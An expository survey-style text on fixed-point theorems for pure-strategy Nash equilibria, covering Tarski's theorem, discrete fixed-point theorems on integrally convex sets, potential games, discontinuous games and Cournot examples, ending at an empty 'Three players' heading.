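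The swap on {0,1} shows that Tarski's theorem has no direct analogue for decreasing maps. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* notes that it is easy to construct games with decreasing best responses and no equilibrium. If there are only two players, however, reversing the order of one player's strategies turns decreasing best responses into increasing ones.

Which games the theory covers depends partly on how we order their strategies. In a model of an arms race over several periods, Milgrom and Roberts find that the game is supermodular if we order strategies by the stock of weapons in each period, but not if we order them by new investment.

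With a suitable order, Tarski's theorem can also apply to problems in which people have opposed interests. Oyama uses it to prove that a group of men and an equally large group of women always have a stable matching, in which no man and woman prefer each other to their partners. Each person names a partner, and the choices need not be mutual. The map gives every man his favourite among the women who like him at least as much as the man they have named, and does the same for every woman. One list of choices ranks above another if it is at least as good for every man and at least as bad for every woman. The map is monotone because when the women have named worse partners, each man has more women to choose from. Its fixed points are the stable matchings, and the greatest fixed point is the best stable matching for all the men and the worst for all the women.

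No order works for matching pennies, however. *Strategic complementarity in games* concedes that the theory's scope is "relatively narrow" when the order is part of the game's description, as it is when strategies are prices or quantities. Most games qualify if we may choose the order after finding the equilibria, but this is little help in proving that an equilibrium exists. Whether responses rise in practice is also an empirical question. The survey cites a study of Belgian manufacturers by Amiti and colleagues (2019), in which large firms responded strongly to their competitors' prices and small firms did not respond at all.

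## Finite strategy sets: why continuity and convexity do not carry over

Many choices come in whole units, such as the number of shops to open or workers to hire. A set like {0, 1, …, m} is compact, and every function on it is continuous, so two of Brouwer's three conditions hold for every map from a finite set to itself. These two conditions do not guarantee a fixed point, since the map on {0, 1} that swaps 0 and 1 has none. The third condition, convexity, fails for every finite set with more than one point.

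Randomising makes the strategy sets convex, but a firm that wants to know how many shops to open may need an equilibrium in pure strategies. In *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, Luckraz (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the lack of a natural topology on finite strategy sets, and notes that few known conditions are both necessary and sufficient for a pure equilibrium.

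### The reflection on a grid

The reflection of {0, 1, …, m} sends x to m − x. A fixed point must satisfy 2x = m, so there is one if m is even and none if m is odd. The same formula on the whole interval [0, m] always fixes m/2, but for odd m that point lies between two integers.

A stronger form of continuity would not help. The reflection preserves all distances, so it sends neighbouring grid points to neighbouring grid points. If a limit on how far apart a map may send neighbours were strict enough to exclude the reflection, it would also exclude every non-constant map.

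Iimura and Watanabe (2012), in *Existence of a pure strategy equilibrium in finite symmetric games*, give a game in which this matters. Two players choose numbers from [0, 1], and their payoffs are

u₁ = 1 − 2|a₁ + a₂ − 1|, u₂ = 1 − 2|a₂ − a₁|.

Player 1's best response is 1 − a₂, and player 2's is to copy player 1, so the only equilibrium is (½, ½). If the players may choose only 0 or 1, the game becomes matching pennies. If they choose from the multiples of 1/m, the equilibrium exists for even m but not for odd m, however fine the grid is.

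An approximate equilibrium still exists. For odd m, suppose both players choose ½ − 1/(2m), the grid point just below the middle. Player 2 is playing a best response, and player 1 could gain only 2/m by moving up one step.

The same is true of rounding in general. Let f be a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, and round its values to the nearest multiple of 1/m. By Brouwer's theorem f has a fixed point z, and some grid point x is within 1/(2m) of z. Since f(z) = z, the distance from f(x) to z is at most the amount by which f can vary over a distance of 1/(2m). Rounding changes f(x) by at most another 1/(2m), so the rounded map moves x by at most 1/m plus that variation. Because f is continuous, this bound shrinks to zero as the grid gets finer, but the rounded map may still have no exact fixed point.

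A monotone map, by contrast, stays monotone when its values are rounded. If x ≤ y, then f(x) ≤ f(y), and rounding cannot reverse that order. The rounded map therefore has an exact fixed point on the finite lattice by Tarski's theorem.

### Direction-preserving maps

A map from {0, 1, …, m} to itself cannot lower 0 or raise m. If it has no fixed point, it raises 0 and lowers m, so for some x it raises x but lowers x + 1. Excluding this reversal therefore guarantees a fixed point.

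In several dimensions, two grid points are neighbours if no coordinate differs by more than 1, so diagonal steps count. A map is direction-preserving if it never raises a coordinate at one point and lowers the same coordinate at a neighbour. It may raise the coordinate at one point and leave it unchanged at the neighbour. The reflection for odd m is not direction-preserving because it fails this condition in the middle of the grid. For even m it is, because the fixed point separates the points that move up from those that move down.

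On a line, this condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. It is more useful in higher dimensions, where the map may leave the first coordinate unchanged at some points and the second coordinate unchanged at others. It then remains to prove that the map leaves all coordinates unchanged at some single point.

Such a theorem also needs a substitute for convexity. In 2003 Takuya Iimura published one for sets of grid points with the following property: every point of the convex hull is less than 1 away, in each coordinate, from some point of the set. Iimura, Murota and Tamura (2004), in *Discrete Fixed Point Theorem Reconsidered*, showed that the theorem was false. Their counterexample has five points and a set-valued map:

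| Point | Image | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| a = (0, 1, 0) | e | (4, −1, 1) |
| b = (1, 0, 0) | e | (3, 0, 1) |
| c = (2, 0, 0) | a and e | (0, ½, ½) |
| d = (3, 0, 0) | a | (−3, 1, 0) |
| e = (4, 0, 1) | a | (−4, 1, −1) |

For c, the displacement leads to the nearest point on the segment between a and e, which is the segment's midpoint (2, ½, ½). The only neighbouring pairs are a and b, b and c, c and d, and d and e. No coordinate of the displacement changes sign between neighbours, so the map is direction-preserving, but it has no fixed point.

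The problem with the set is that the midpoint of a and e is not a weighted average of nearby points of the set, since c is the only one of the five points near it. Iimura and his co-authors therefore required the set to be integrally convex, a condition that Paola Favati and Fabio Tardella introduced in 1990. It means that every point y of the convex hull is a weighted average of points of the set that differ from y by less than 1 in each coordinate. All rectangular grids satisfy this condition, so Iimura's applications of the 2003 theorem to games and to markets with indivisible goods remained valid. *Recent Progress on Integrally Convex Functions* (2022) notes that integrally convex sets include the other classes of discrete convex sets.

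The corrected theorem applies to a set-valued map F from a nonempty finite integrally convex set X to itself. Each F(x) must be nonempty and contain every grid point in its convex hull. F must also be direction-preserving, where the displacement at x is the vector from x to the nearest point in the convex hull of F(x). Under these conditions, some x in X belongs to F(x).

### Brouwer's theorem on a finite set

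The proof uses Brouwer's theorem. It is simplest for a single-valued map f. Because X is integrally convex, we can cut its convex hull into small simplices whose corners are neighbours in X. Extend f linearly over each simplex, as in the proof of Kakutani's theorem. The result is a continuous function on a compact convex set, so it has a fixed point y. If y is the average of corners x with positive weights λₓ, then

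Σ λₓ(f(x) − x) = 0.

The corners are neighbours, so in any coordinate the displacements f(x) − x cannot have opposite signs. Their weighted sum is zero, so every displacement with a positive weight must be zero, and its corner is a fixed point of f. For a set-valued map, we replace f(x) with the point of the convex hull of F(x) nearest to x. If the displacement is zero, x lies in that hull, and therefore in F(x).

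The linear extension of the swap of 0 and 1 is 1 − x. Its fixed point is ½, where the displacements +1 and −1 cancel. In the five-point example, the displacements of a and e also cancel at their midpoint. The map can move a and e in opposite directions because they are not neighbours.

Other versions weaken the condition on the map. In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng required it only for corners of the same simplex in some chosen subdivision, which is all that the proof uses. Zaifu Yang required only that the displacement vectors at neighbouring points have a non-negative inner product. This is enough because the squared length of the weighted sum above is zero and no term in its expansion is negative, so each displacement must be zero.

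Van der Laan, Talman and Yang (2009) go further in *Solving Discrete Systems of Nonlinear Equations*, allowing displacements to cancel and excluding only the case where the same coordinate has the largest displacement at two corners of a simplex but with opposite signs. Three corners may then have displacements (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), which add up to zero although none is zero. A fixed point of the linear extension therefore no longer leads to a fixed point of the map. Van der Laan and his co-authors instead add a condition at the boundary of the set and walk from simplex to simplex, much as in the proof of Sperner's lemma.

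Danilov and Koshevoy (2007), in *Existence of Fixed Points for Mappings of Finite Sets*, define both continuity and convexity without a grid, using a relation that specifies which points are close to each other.

### What direction preservation requires of best responses

Although the condition on the set is mild, the condition on the map is severe when the map consists of best responses. Suppose each player chooses from an interval of whole numbers, and player 1's only best response is c to one profile of the others' actions and d to a neighbouring profile, with c greater than d. The best-response map raises player 1's action from c − 1 to c against the first profile and lowers it from c to d against the second. The two starting points, including the others' actions, are neighbours, so the map is not direction-preserving.

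Without ties, then, no player's best response can change, and the equilibrium is obvious. If there are ties and each set of best responses is an interval of whole numbers, the map is direction-preserving exactly when each player's sets of best responses to any two neighbouring profiles share an action.

This is a discrete version of a closed graph, and ordinary games rarely satisfy it. Suppose a firm prefers to make 4 units if its rival makes 6, and 3 units if its rival makes 7. If the firm's profit varies continuously with the rival's output, the firm is indifferent between 3 and 4 at some rival output between 6 and 7. The grid leaves out that output, so this tie does not occur in the discrete game.

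The version by Chen and Deng is more useful because we can choose the subdivision. Suppose each of two firms has a best response that falls by at most one unit when the other makes one more. We cut each square of the grid along the diagonal on which one output rises and the other falls. Along every edge, the gap between a firm's best response and its output then changes by at most 1, so it cannot go from positive to negative without being zero in between. An equilibrium in whole numbers therefore exists. If both best responses rise this slowly instead, the other diagonal works. In the game where player 1 reflects and player 2 copies, the two players require different diagonals, so the proof fails, as it must for odd m.

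Van der Laan and colleagues apply their theorem to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much of the same good to produce and the price falls as total output rises. They prove that with linear demand and quadratic costs, an equilibrium in whole units exists for any number of firms. This goes beyond Tarski's theorem, which applies directly to falling best responses only with two players.

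### Criteria that use neither topology nor order

Alexander Abian proved in 1968 that a map f from a finite set D to itself has a fixed point if and only if D is not the union of three disjoint sets A, B and C, each disjoint from its own image:

A ∩ f(A) = B ∩ f(B) = C ∩ f(C) = ∅.

One direction is immediate, because a fixed point in A also belongs to f(A). For the other, suppose that f has no fixed point. We want to colour the points with three colours so that each point and its image have different colours. Applying f repeatedly leads every point into a cycle. Two colours are enough for an even cycle, and three for an odd one. The remaining points lead into the cycles, so we can work outwards from them and give each point a colour different from its image's.

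In matching pennies, the best-response map cycles through all four profiles, so two colours are enough to give each profile a different colour from its image. The map 0 → 1 → 2 → 0 needs three. Luckraz (2014) proves in *A note on the relationship between the isotone assumption of the Abian-Brown …* that for a map without fixed points, two sets suffice exactly when every cycle has even length. *Abian's Fixed Point Theorem*, a computer-checked version by Trybulec, also allows f to take values outside its domain D. Mąkowski and Wiśniewski showed soon after Abian that his criterion holds for infinite sets too, and Al-Kuleab and Jarboui (2025) give a simple proof of their result in *On the Abian-Makowski-Wisniewski fixed point Theorem*.

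Three sets are not always enough for set-valued maps. If F(x) consists of every point except x, then F has no fixed point, but any two points must be in different sets. Luckraz and Huang (2022) extended the criterion to set-valued maps in *On a Fixed Point Theorem for General Multivalued Mappings on Finite Sets* and used it to characterise the finite games that have a pure equilibrium.

These criteria are both necessary and sufficient, but they are little help with a particular game. To find the three sets, or show that no such sets exist, we need to know the whole map, and once we know it, it is easier to check whether any point belongs to its own image.

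Another criterion for finite sets depends on which players influence each other. Sato and Kawasaki (2008), in *Discrete fixed point theorems and their applications to the game theory*, describe a theorem of Mau-Hsiang Shih and Jian-Lang Dong about maps on lists of zeros and ones. At each list, there is an arrow from coordinate j to coordinate i if flipping j alone would change the ith coordinate of the map's value. If the arrows form no loop at any list, the map has exactly one fixed point. In matching pennies, each player's choice changes the other's best response, so the arrows form a loop. If one player instead has an action that is always strictly best, there is no loop and the theorem applies.

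### Order without a lattice

On finite sets, we can also weaken the conditions of Tarski's theorem. Sato and Kawasaki (2007), in *Discrete fixed point theorems and their application to Nash equilibrium*, start with a point x₀ that has some image x₁ ≥ x₀ and only finitely many points above it. They require that whenever a point y in F(x) is strictly above x, some point of F(y) is at least y. We can therefore keep moving up from x₀ until we reach a fixed point, which must happen eventually because there are only finitely many points above x₀.

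This argument does not need least upper bounds. If we remove (1, 1) from the grid of pairs from {0, 1, 2}, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) no longer have a least upper bound, because (2, 1) and (1, 2) are both minimal upper bounds. The set is then not a lattice, but it still has a least element, so every monotone map on it has a fixed point. This does not contradict Davis's converse to Tarski's theorem, which is about lattices.

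Sato and Kawasaki apply the result to games in which, for every best response to a profile, each higher profile has a best response that is at least as high. They allow the order to be reversed for some players. Tarski's theorem applies to several examples that they describe as outside its scope, because the greatest best responses in these games are monotone and the profiles of a finite game with linearly ordered actions always form a lattice. One of their reasons for excluding these examples is that the players have more than one best response. The result about maps adds more than its application to games.

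Takeshita and Kawasaki (2012), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for the Existence of a Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibrium*, weaken the condition on games further. It is enough to find a subset of each player's actions, at least one of them with two or more actions, and an order on each subset, such that some choice of best responses stays within the subsets and rises. One of their examples is this game, with player 1 choosing the row:

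| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Row 2 | 2, 1 | 5, 4 | 4, 2 |
| Row 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |

In the original order, player 2's best response falls from column 3 to column 2 as player 1 moves from row 1 to row 2. If we drop row 3 and put the columns in the order 1, 3, 2, both players' best responses rise. From row 1 and column 1, repeated best responses lead to column 3, then row 2, and then column 2, where the players reach the equilibrium.

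This condition is almost necessary in two-player games. If there is a pure equilibrium, either the condition holds or the equilibrium is isolated, meaning it is a best response only to itself. The proof starts with the equilibrium and builds the subsets and orders around it, so the result does not help much in proving that an equilibrium exists. The result also fails for three players, as a counterexample by Takeshita and Kawasaki shows.

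### Symmetry and concave payoffs

Iimura and Watanabe prove that a finite symmetric game has a pure equilibrium if every player chooses from the same interval of whole numbers and the payoffs are integrally concave, a discrete form of concavity. In at least one equilibrium, any two players' actions differ by at most 1. A payoff function on a grid can be extended over each unit cube separately by giving each point the highest weighted average of the values at nearby grid points, using only weights that make the grid points themselves average to that point. The payoff is integrally concave if the pieces together form a concave function.

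When two players share the payoff −|m − a₁ − a₂|, each player's best response is m minus the other's action. The payoff is integrally concave. If m is odd, no symmetric equilibrium exists because actions must be integers, but the pair (½(m − 1), ½(m + 1)), whose actions differ by one, is an equilibrium.

To find the equilibrium in general, we look at profiles where all players choose the same number. If none of these is an equilibrium, there is a number z such that every player wants to move up when all choose z, and every player wants to move down when all choose z + 1. If we then move the players from z to z + 1 one at a time, we reach an equilibrium along the way. With n players and m actions each, this takes at most 4(m + n − 1) payoff evaluations.

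Neither symmetry nor integral concavity alone guarantees a pure-strategy equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has no such equilibrium; it is symmetric, but its payoffs are not integrally concave. Matching pennies has none either. Its payoffs are integrally concave, as they are in any game where each player has two actions, but the game is not symmetric.

Restricting an ordinary concave function to the grid does not guarantee a pure equilibrium either. Iimura and Watanabe give a symmetric game with the actions 0, 1 and 2 in which each payoff is the restriction of a concave function on the square. The best responses to 0, 1 and 2 are 2, 0 and 1, so there is no pure equilibrium. If the players could choose any number in [0, 2], Kakutani's theorem would guarantee one.

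Their condition also limits how a player's payoff varies with the other players' actions, which they call "a bit too strong". The proof is based on whether moving one step up or down would improve a player's payoff, rather than on the player's best response. These directions of improvement have a property similar to direction preservation. Iimura and Watanabe found a fixed-point proof for games with at most three players or at most three actions each, but left the general case open.

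### Potential games

In some games, one function keeps track of every player's incentives. Robert Rosenthal used such a function in 1973, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the theory in 1996. A function P of the action profile is a potential if, whenever one player changes action, P changes by the same amount as that player's payoff:

uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = P(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

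In a finite game, P has a maximum at some profile. That profile is a pure equilibrium, because any player who gained by leaving it would raise P. This proof uses no fixed-point theorem and needs no distance or order on the actions. It also works for an ordinal potential, which only has to rise exactly when the deviating player's payoff rises. *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs of this result and that matching pennies has no pure equilibrium.

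The effort game with payoffs ab − 2a + a²/2, where a is a player's own effort and b the partner's, has the potential

P(a, b) = ab − 2a + a²/2 − 2b + b²/2.

When the possible efforts are 0, 1 and 2, the maximum is 0. It occurs at (0, 0) and (2, 2), the two equilibria that Tarski's theorem gives.

Cournot competition with linear demand also has a potential. If the price is A − bQ, where Q is total output, and firm i has the cost cᵢ(qᵢ), then

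P = A Σᵢ qᵢ − b Σᵢ qᵢ² − b Σ_{i<j} qᵢqⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢ(qᵢ).

The terms that contain qᵢ add up to firm i's profit, so when firm i changes its output, P changes by the same amount as its profit. An equilibrium in whole units therefore exists for any number of firms and any cost functions, as long as each firm can choose from only finitely many quantities. For this game, the proof using the potential is shorter and more general than one using the theorem of van der Laan and colleagues, which requires quadratic costs.

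Matching pennies has no potential, not even an ordinal one, because the potential would have to rise at every step of the cycle through the four profiles and then return to its original value. Iimura and Watanabe also give a symmetric game with integrally concave payoffs that has no ordinal potential, and a potential game whose payoffs are not integrally concave.

### Order as a topology

A topology specifies which subsets are open, and a map is continuous if the points it sends into any given open set also form an open set. In the usual topology on a finite set, every subset is open, so every map is continuous. Under other topologies, continuity can exclude some maps. Pavel Alexandrov showed in 1937 that orders also give rise to topologies. In the Alexandrov topology of a partially ordered set, a subset is open if, along with each of its points, it contains everything above that point.

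The continuous maps in this topology are exactly the monotone ones. Suppose f is monotone, V is open and f(x) is in V. If y ≥ x, then f(y) ≥ f(x), so f(y) is in V too. The points that f sends into V therefore form an open set. Conversely, suppose f is continuous and x ≤ y. The set of points at or above f(x) is open, so the points that f sends into it form an open set. This set contains x and therefore y, so f(x) ≤ f(y).

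For {0, 1} with 0 below 1, the open sets are the empty set, {1} and the whole set. The preimage of {1} under the swap is {0}, which is not open, so the swap is not continuous. The proof also works for infinite sets, so the upward step on [0, 1] is continuous in this topology despite its jump.

Every topology on a finite set comes from an order of this kind, if we allow preorders, in which two different points may each be at or below the other. *Surprising occurrences of order structures in mathematics* (2023) presents this as a one-to-one correspondence. It also mentions that Alexandrov called his spaces "discrete spaces", a name now used for the topology in which every subset is open. Partial orders correspond to the topologies in which, for any two different points, some open set contains one but not the other. *2-Dimension from the topological viewpoint* therefore treats finite spaces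 of this kind and finite partially ordered sets as the same objects.

These spaces can have holes too. One example has four points, with a and b both below c and d, and no other comparisons. The map that swaps a with b and c with d is monotone and has no fixed point. The four points are a finite model of a circle, and the map corresponds to a half turn. A finite lattice has no holes, because it can be shrunk continuously to its least element. The Lefschetz number of every monotone map on it is therefore 1, and a version of Lefschetz's theorem for finite spaces gives a fixed point. This is a topological proof of Tarski's theorem for finite lattices. *A Lefschetz fixed point theorem for multivalued maps of finite spaces* (Barmak, Mrozek and Wanner, 2020) extends this kind of theorem to set-valued maps.

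Topology can therefore be applied to finite sets, but this form of it requires a suitable order, and in a game we still have to show that best responses are monotone. Order arguments are common for finite games because their conditions still hold when we remove actions. If a payoff has increasing differences on an interval, it also has them on every grid inside that interval, so a supermodular game with one-dimensional strategies still has a pure equilibrium whichever finite set of actions remains. A potential function also remains valid when we remove actions, and it requires no order. Quasi-concave payoffs and continuous best responses on the interval do not guarantee a pure equilibrium on the grid, because the fixed point given by Brouwer's or Kakutani's theorem may not be on the grid.

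## Continuous strategy sets: jumps, non-concave payoffs and decreasing responses

When players can choose any number in an interval, a fixed point cannot fall between two available strategies. The interval [0,1] is compact, convex and a complete lattice, so it meets all three theorems' conditions on the strategy set. Whether a theorem applies then depends on the best responses, which may jump, have gaps if payoffs are not quasi-concave, or fall when other players' actions rise.

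### Upward and downward jumps

Brouwer's theorem excludes every jump, and Tarski's fixed-point theorem excludes every decrease. On an interval, a weaker condition than either is enough. A function f has no downward jumps if, at every x,

lim sup f(y) as y rises to x ≤ f(x) ≤ lim inf f(y) as y falls to x.

In other words, f may not jump down between points just to the left of x and x itself, or between x and points just to its right. It may jump up or fall continuously. All continuous functions and all increasing functions satisfy this condition.

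Tarski called such functions "quasi-increasing" and proved an intersection theorem for them in the same 1955 paper. Suppose f has no downward jumps and g has no upward jumps. If f is at or above g at the left end of an interval and at or below g at the right end, the two graphs meet. Tarski's first version required f to be monotone and g to be continuous, but in 1949 A. P. Morse noticed that weaker conditions suffice for real functions.

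If g(x) = x, the conditions at the two ends hold automatically, and the theorem implies that every function from [0,1] to itself without downward jumps has a fixed point. The proof, like that of Tarski's other theorem, uses the set U of points x with x ≤ f(x). Let u be the least upper bound of U. If u is in U, then f(u) ≥ u by definition. If not, points of U approach u from the left, and f(x) ≥ x at each of them. Since f does not jump down at u, again f(u) ≥ u. To the right of u, f(x) < x, and f does not jump down just after u, so f(u) ≤ u. If u = 1, then f(u) ≤ u because f takes no value above 1. Therefore f(u) = u.

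For example, let f(x) be ½ − x for x < ½ and 3/2 − x for x ≥ ½. This function decreases on each piece and jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½, so it is neither continuous nor monotone. It has no downward jumps, and its fixed points are ¼ and ¾.

A more recent theorem allows a different set of jumps. Herings, van der Laan and colleagues (2008), in *A fixed point theorem for discontinuous functions*, consider functions from a polytope to itself. Their condition is that every point x that is not fixed has a neighbourhood in which

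(f(y) − y) · (f(z) − z) ≥ 0

for all y and z. This means that f never moves two points near x in directions more than 90 degrees apart. A continuous function satisfies the condition, because it moves all points near x in almost the same direction, so Brouwer's theorem is a special case. On an interval, the condition allows jumps in either direction as long as they do not cross the diagonal.

| Map on [0,1] | Fixed points | No downward jumps | Condition of Herings and colleagues |
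|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, 1 − x | ½ | yes | yes |
| Upward step | ¼ and ¾ | yes | no |
| Two falling pieces | ¼ and ¾ | yes | no |
| 1 for x below ¼, ½ from ¼ on | ½ | no | yes |
| Downward step | none | no | no |

The fourth map drops from 1 to ½ at x = ¼, but both values are above ¼, so points on both sides move up. At x = ½ the map steps up, so points just left of ½ move down while ½ itself moves up. This violates the condition of Herings and colleagues, even though the map has two fixed points.

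Their theorem works in any finite number of dimensions, while Tarski's intersection theorem requires a total order with no gaps. On a finite chain such as {0,1}, every function is quasi-increasing by Tarski's general definition, including the swap of 0 and 1, which has no fixed point. The theorem also fails on a square. Suppose player 1 responds to a₂ with the upward step, and player 2 responds to a₁ with 1 − a₁. Neither response jumps down, but the two together make a downward step, so there is no equilibrium. If player 1 chooses ¾, player 2 chooses ¼, and player 1 switches to ¼. Player 2 then switches to ¾, and player 1 returns to ¾.

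### Firms that choose quantities

In a symmetric game with one-dimensional strategies, let f(x) be a player's best response when everyone else chooses x. A fixed point of f gives a symmetric equilibrium, and one exists if f has no downward jumps. Economists found this argument several times without knowing of Tarski's theorem. McManus used it in 1962 and 1964 for Cournot competition, and John Roberts and Hugo Sonnenschein used it in 1976. Milgrom and Roberts proved the fixed-point theorem again in 1994, for functions they described as "continuous but for upward jumps".

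The Cournot result requires identical firms, a price P(Q) that does not rise with total output Q, and convex costs, meaning that each extra unit costs at least as much as the one before. To see why responses do not jump down, let Y be the output of a firm's competitors and suppose that the firm chooses the total Q instead of its own output Q − Y. Its profit is

(Q − Y)P(Q) − C(Q − Y).

If Y rises by d, revenue falls by dP(Q) at a total of Q and by dP(Q′), which is no larger, at a larger total Q′. The extra cost of producing up to Q′ instead of Q also falls or stays the same, because costs are convex and the firm now produces less to reach either total. The gain from choosing Q′ over Q therefore never falls as Y rises. This is increasing differences, so the firm's greatest best total never falls either. The firm may cut its own output when its competitors produce more, but never by more than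 their increase, so its response cannot jump down.

*Nash Equilibrium in Games with Quasi-Monotonic Best-Responses* (Amir and De Castro, 2013) extends the method to two players who are not alike. One player's response must be continuous and increasing, and the other's must have no downward jumps. Applying one response after the other then gives a function without downward jumps, whose fixed points correspond to equilibria. By symmetry, an equilibrium also exists if one response is continuous and decreasing and the other has no upward jumps. Both results need one-dimensional strategies, and extending them to more players takes further assumptions, such as that there are only two types of player.

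A duopoly in Novshek (1984), in *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium*, shows what can happen otherwise. Both firms have constant unit costs, about 1.10 for firm 1 and 0.95 for firm 2. The price falls quickly at first, stays just above 1 while total output goes from 0.99 to about 5.26, and then collapses. Firm 1's response is continuous and decreasing, but firm 2's has an upward jump:

- If firm 1 produces nothing, firm 2 produces about 0.52 and earns a high price.
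- Firm 1 then enters with about 0.19.
- This makes the high price less profitable for firm 2, which floods the market with about 5.08 units at a price of 1.
- Firm 1 cannot cover its costs at that price and leaves, and firm 2 goes back to 0.52.

The firms have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Their costs are convex, so they meet every condition of the symmetric theorem except being identical.

### Payoffs that jump

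Dasgupta and Maskin proved in 1986 that some games with discontinuous payoffs have a pure equilibrium. Their theorem assumes compact convex strategy sets and quasi-concave payoffs. It also assumes that no player's payoff drops suddenly at a limit of strategy profiles, and that the highest payoff a player can get does not rise suddenly at a limit of the others' strategies. These last two conditions together ensure that best responses exist and have a closed graph, so Kakutani's theorem applies.

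These conditions exclude many economic games. In an auction, a bidder's payoff jumps when their bid passes a competitor's. Suppose two people bid for a painting that each values at 1. They choose bids from 0 to 1, the higher bidder pays their own bid and gets the painting, and a coin toss decides ties. There is no best response to a bid below 1, for the same reason as in the pricing game with two firms, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply to the best-response map. The auction still has an equilibrium, in which both bid 1.

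Reny's *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (1999) gives a condition that covers this case. A player can secure a payoff at a profile x if some strategy gives the player at least that payoff when the others play their strategies in x or any strategies close to them. A game is better-reply secure if, whenever a sequence of profiles converges to a non-equilibrium profile x and the players' payoffs converge to limits αᵢ, some player i can secure more than αᵢ at x. Reny proved that a better-reply secure game has a pure equilibrium if the strategy sets are compact and convex and the payoffs are bounded and quasi-concave.

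The auction meets the condition. Suppose the higher bid in x is m < 1. Near x, the bidders' payoffs add up to 1 minus the higher bid, so in the limit they add up to 1 − m, and one bidder gets at most half of that. This bidder can secure almost 1 − m by bidding slightly more than m, even if the other bid changes a little. If one bidder bids 1 and the other bids less, the first earns nothing in the limit and can secure a positive payoff with a bid between the two. The only remaining profile is (1, 1), which is the equilibrium.

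Maurice Sion's 1958 example shows that quasi-concavity and compactness are not enough to guarantee an equilibrium. Two players choose numbers x₁ and x₂ from [0,1]. Player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if x₁ = 0 and x₂ ≤ ½, or if x₁ = 1 and x₂ > ½. Otherwise no one pays. Player 1 can win the dollar against any x₂, and player 2 can avoid paying against any x₁, so there is no equilibrium. Better-reply security fails at (0, ½) because both payoffs are 0 when x₂ approaches ½ from above and x₁ stays at 0. Player 2 can never earn more than 0, and no single choice of player 1 wins against every x₂ near ½.

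Proofs of such theorems usually apply Kakutani's theorem or an extension of it, but not to best responses. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, describes the common method, which is to assume that there is no equilibrium and build a set-valued map from strategies that would improve some player's payoff. At a fixed point of this map, a strategy would have to be better than itself, which is impossible.

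Baye and colleagues proved in 1993 that a symmetric game with compact convex strategy sets and quasi-concave payoffs has a symmetric equilibrium if it meets the following condition. Whenever everyone choosing z is not an equilibrium, there is a single strategy ẑ that, for every z′ close to z, does better than z′ when all the others choose z′.

Suppose there is no symmetric equilibrium. Then every z has such a neighbourhood, and by compactness finitely many of them cover the strategy set. Let g(w) be a weighted average of the corresponding strategies ẑ, where each weight varies continuously with w and is positive only if w is in the corresponding neighbourhood. By Brouwer's theorem, g(w) = w for some w. Every ẑ with a positive weight does strictly better than w when the others choose w. Payoffs are quasi-concave, so the average of these strategies also does better than w. But the average is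 w, which is a contradiction.

Later authors weakened better-reply security by letting a player use different strategies against different nearby profiles. McLennan and colleagues allowed finitely many strategies in 2011, and Barelli and Meneghel allowed infinitely many in 2013. Another drawback of better-reply security is that it can hold for one set of payoffs and fail for another that ranks the outcomes the same way, even though both have the same pure equilibria. Reny's survey gives versions that avoid this problem, and Crettez, Nessah and Tazdaït weaken the most general of them in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*.

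### Gaps between best replies

If a player's payoff is not quasi-concave, the player's set of best replies may have gaps. Tarski's theorem covers such games if each player's best replies rise with the other players' strategies, as in the effort game.

A topological argument can also deal with some gaps. Nishimura and Friedman proved in 1981 that a game with continuous payoffs on compact convex sets has a pure equilibrium if it meets the following condition. At every profile that is not an equilibrium, some player's best replies must all lie strictly to one side of that player's current action. (If actions have several parts, this need only hold for one part.)

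The proof fills in the gaps by replacing each set of best replies with its convex hull. Kakutani's theorem then gives a profile x in which each player's action is a weighted average of best replies. If x were not an equilibrium, some player's best replies would all lie on one side of that player's action in x, and no average of them could equal it. So x is an equilibrium of the original game.

The effort game does not meet this condition, because at (1, 1) each player's best replies are 0 and 2, which lie on either side of their current effort.

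### Reversing one player's order

Order arguments are harder to apply when best responses are decreasing. Suppose that two firms choose outputs q₁ and q₂ between 0 and 6, have no costs, and sell at the price 12 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), so its best response is 6 − ½q₂. Similarly, firm 2's is 6 − ½q₁. Each firm's best response falls as the other's output rises, so the best-response map is not increasing in the usual order.

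Now describe firm 2's choice by s₂ = 6 − q₂, the amount by which it falls short of full capacity. The firms' profits become

u₁ = q₁(6 + s₂ − q₁) and u₂ = (6 − s₂)(6 + s₂ − q₁).

The cross-partial derivative of each payoff with respect to q₁ and s₂ is 1, so the game is supermodular. The best responses are q₁ = 3 + ½s₂ and s₂ = ½q₁, and each increases with the other player's strategy. *Strategic complementarity in games* credits the method to Vives (1990).

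In the new order, the lowest profile has firm 1 producing nothing and firm 2 producing 6. From there, firm 1 raises its output to 3, firm 2 cuts its output to 4.5, firm 1 raises its output to 3.75, and the outputs converge to the equilibrium (4, 4). From the highest profile, where firm 1 produces 6 and firm 2 produces nothing, they converge to the same equilibrium, with firm 1's output falling and firm 2's rising.

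Brouwer's theorem applies to this game without any change of order, since the responses are continuous. Reversing the order becomes useful when responses are discontinuous. Suppose that a firm must pay a fixed cost of 20 if it produces anything. Its highest profit before the fixed cost is (6 − ½q)², where q is its competitor's output. This is at least 20 only if q is below about 3.06. At that point, the firm's best response drops from about 4.47 to 0. This downward jump rules out a symmetric equilibrium, because if both firms produced 4, each would earn 16 before the fixed cost and lose money after paying it.

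The fixed cost depends only on a firm's own output, so it does not affect increasing differences. In the reversed order, both best responses still rise, and their downward jumps become upward jumps. Tarski's theorem gives the equilibria (0, 6) and (6, 0), in which only one firm produces.

### Three players

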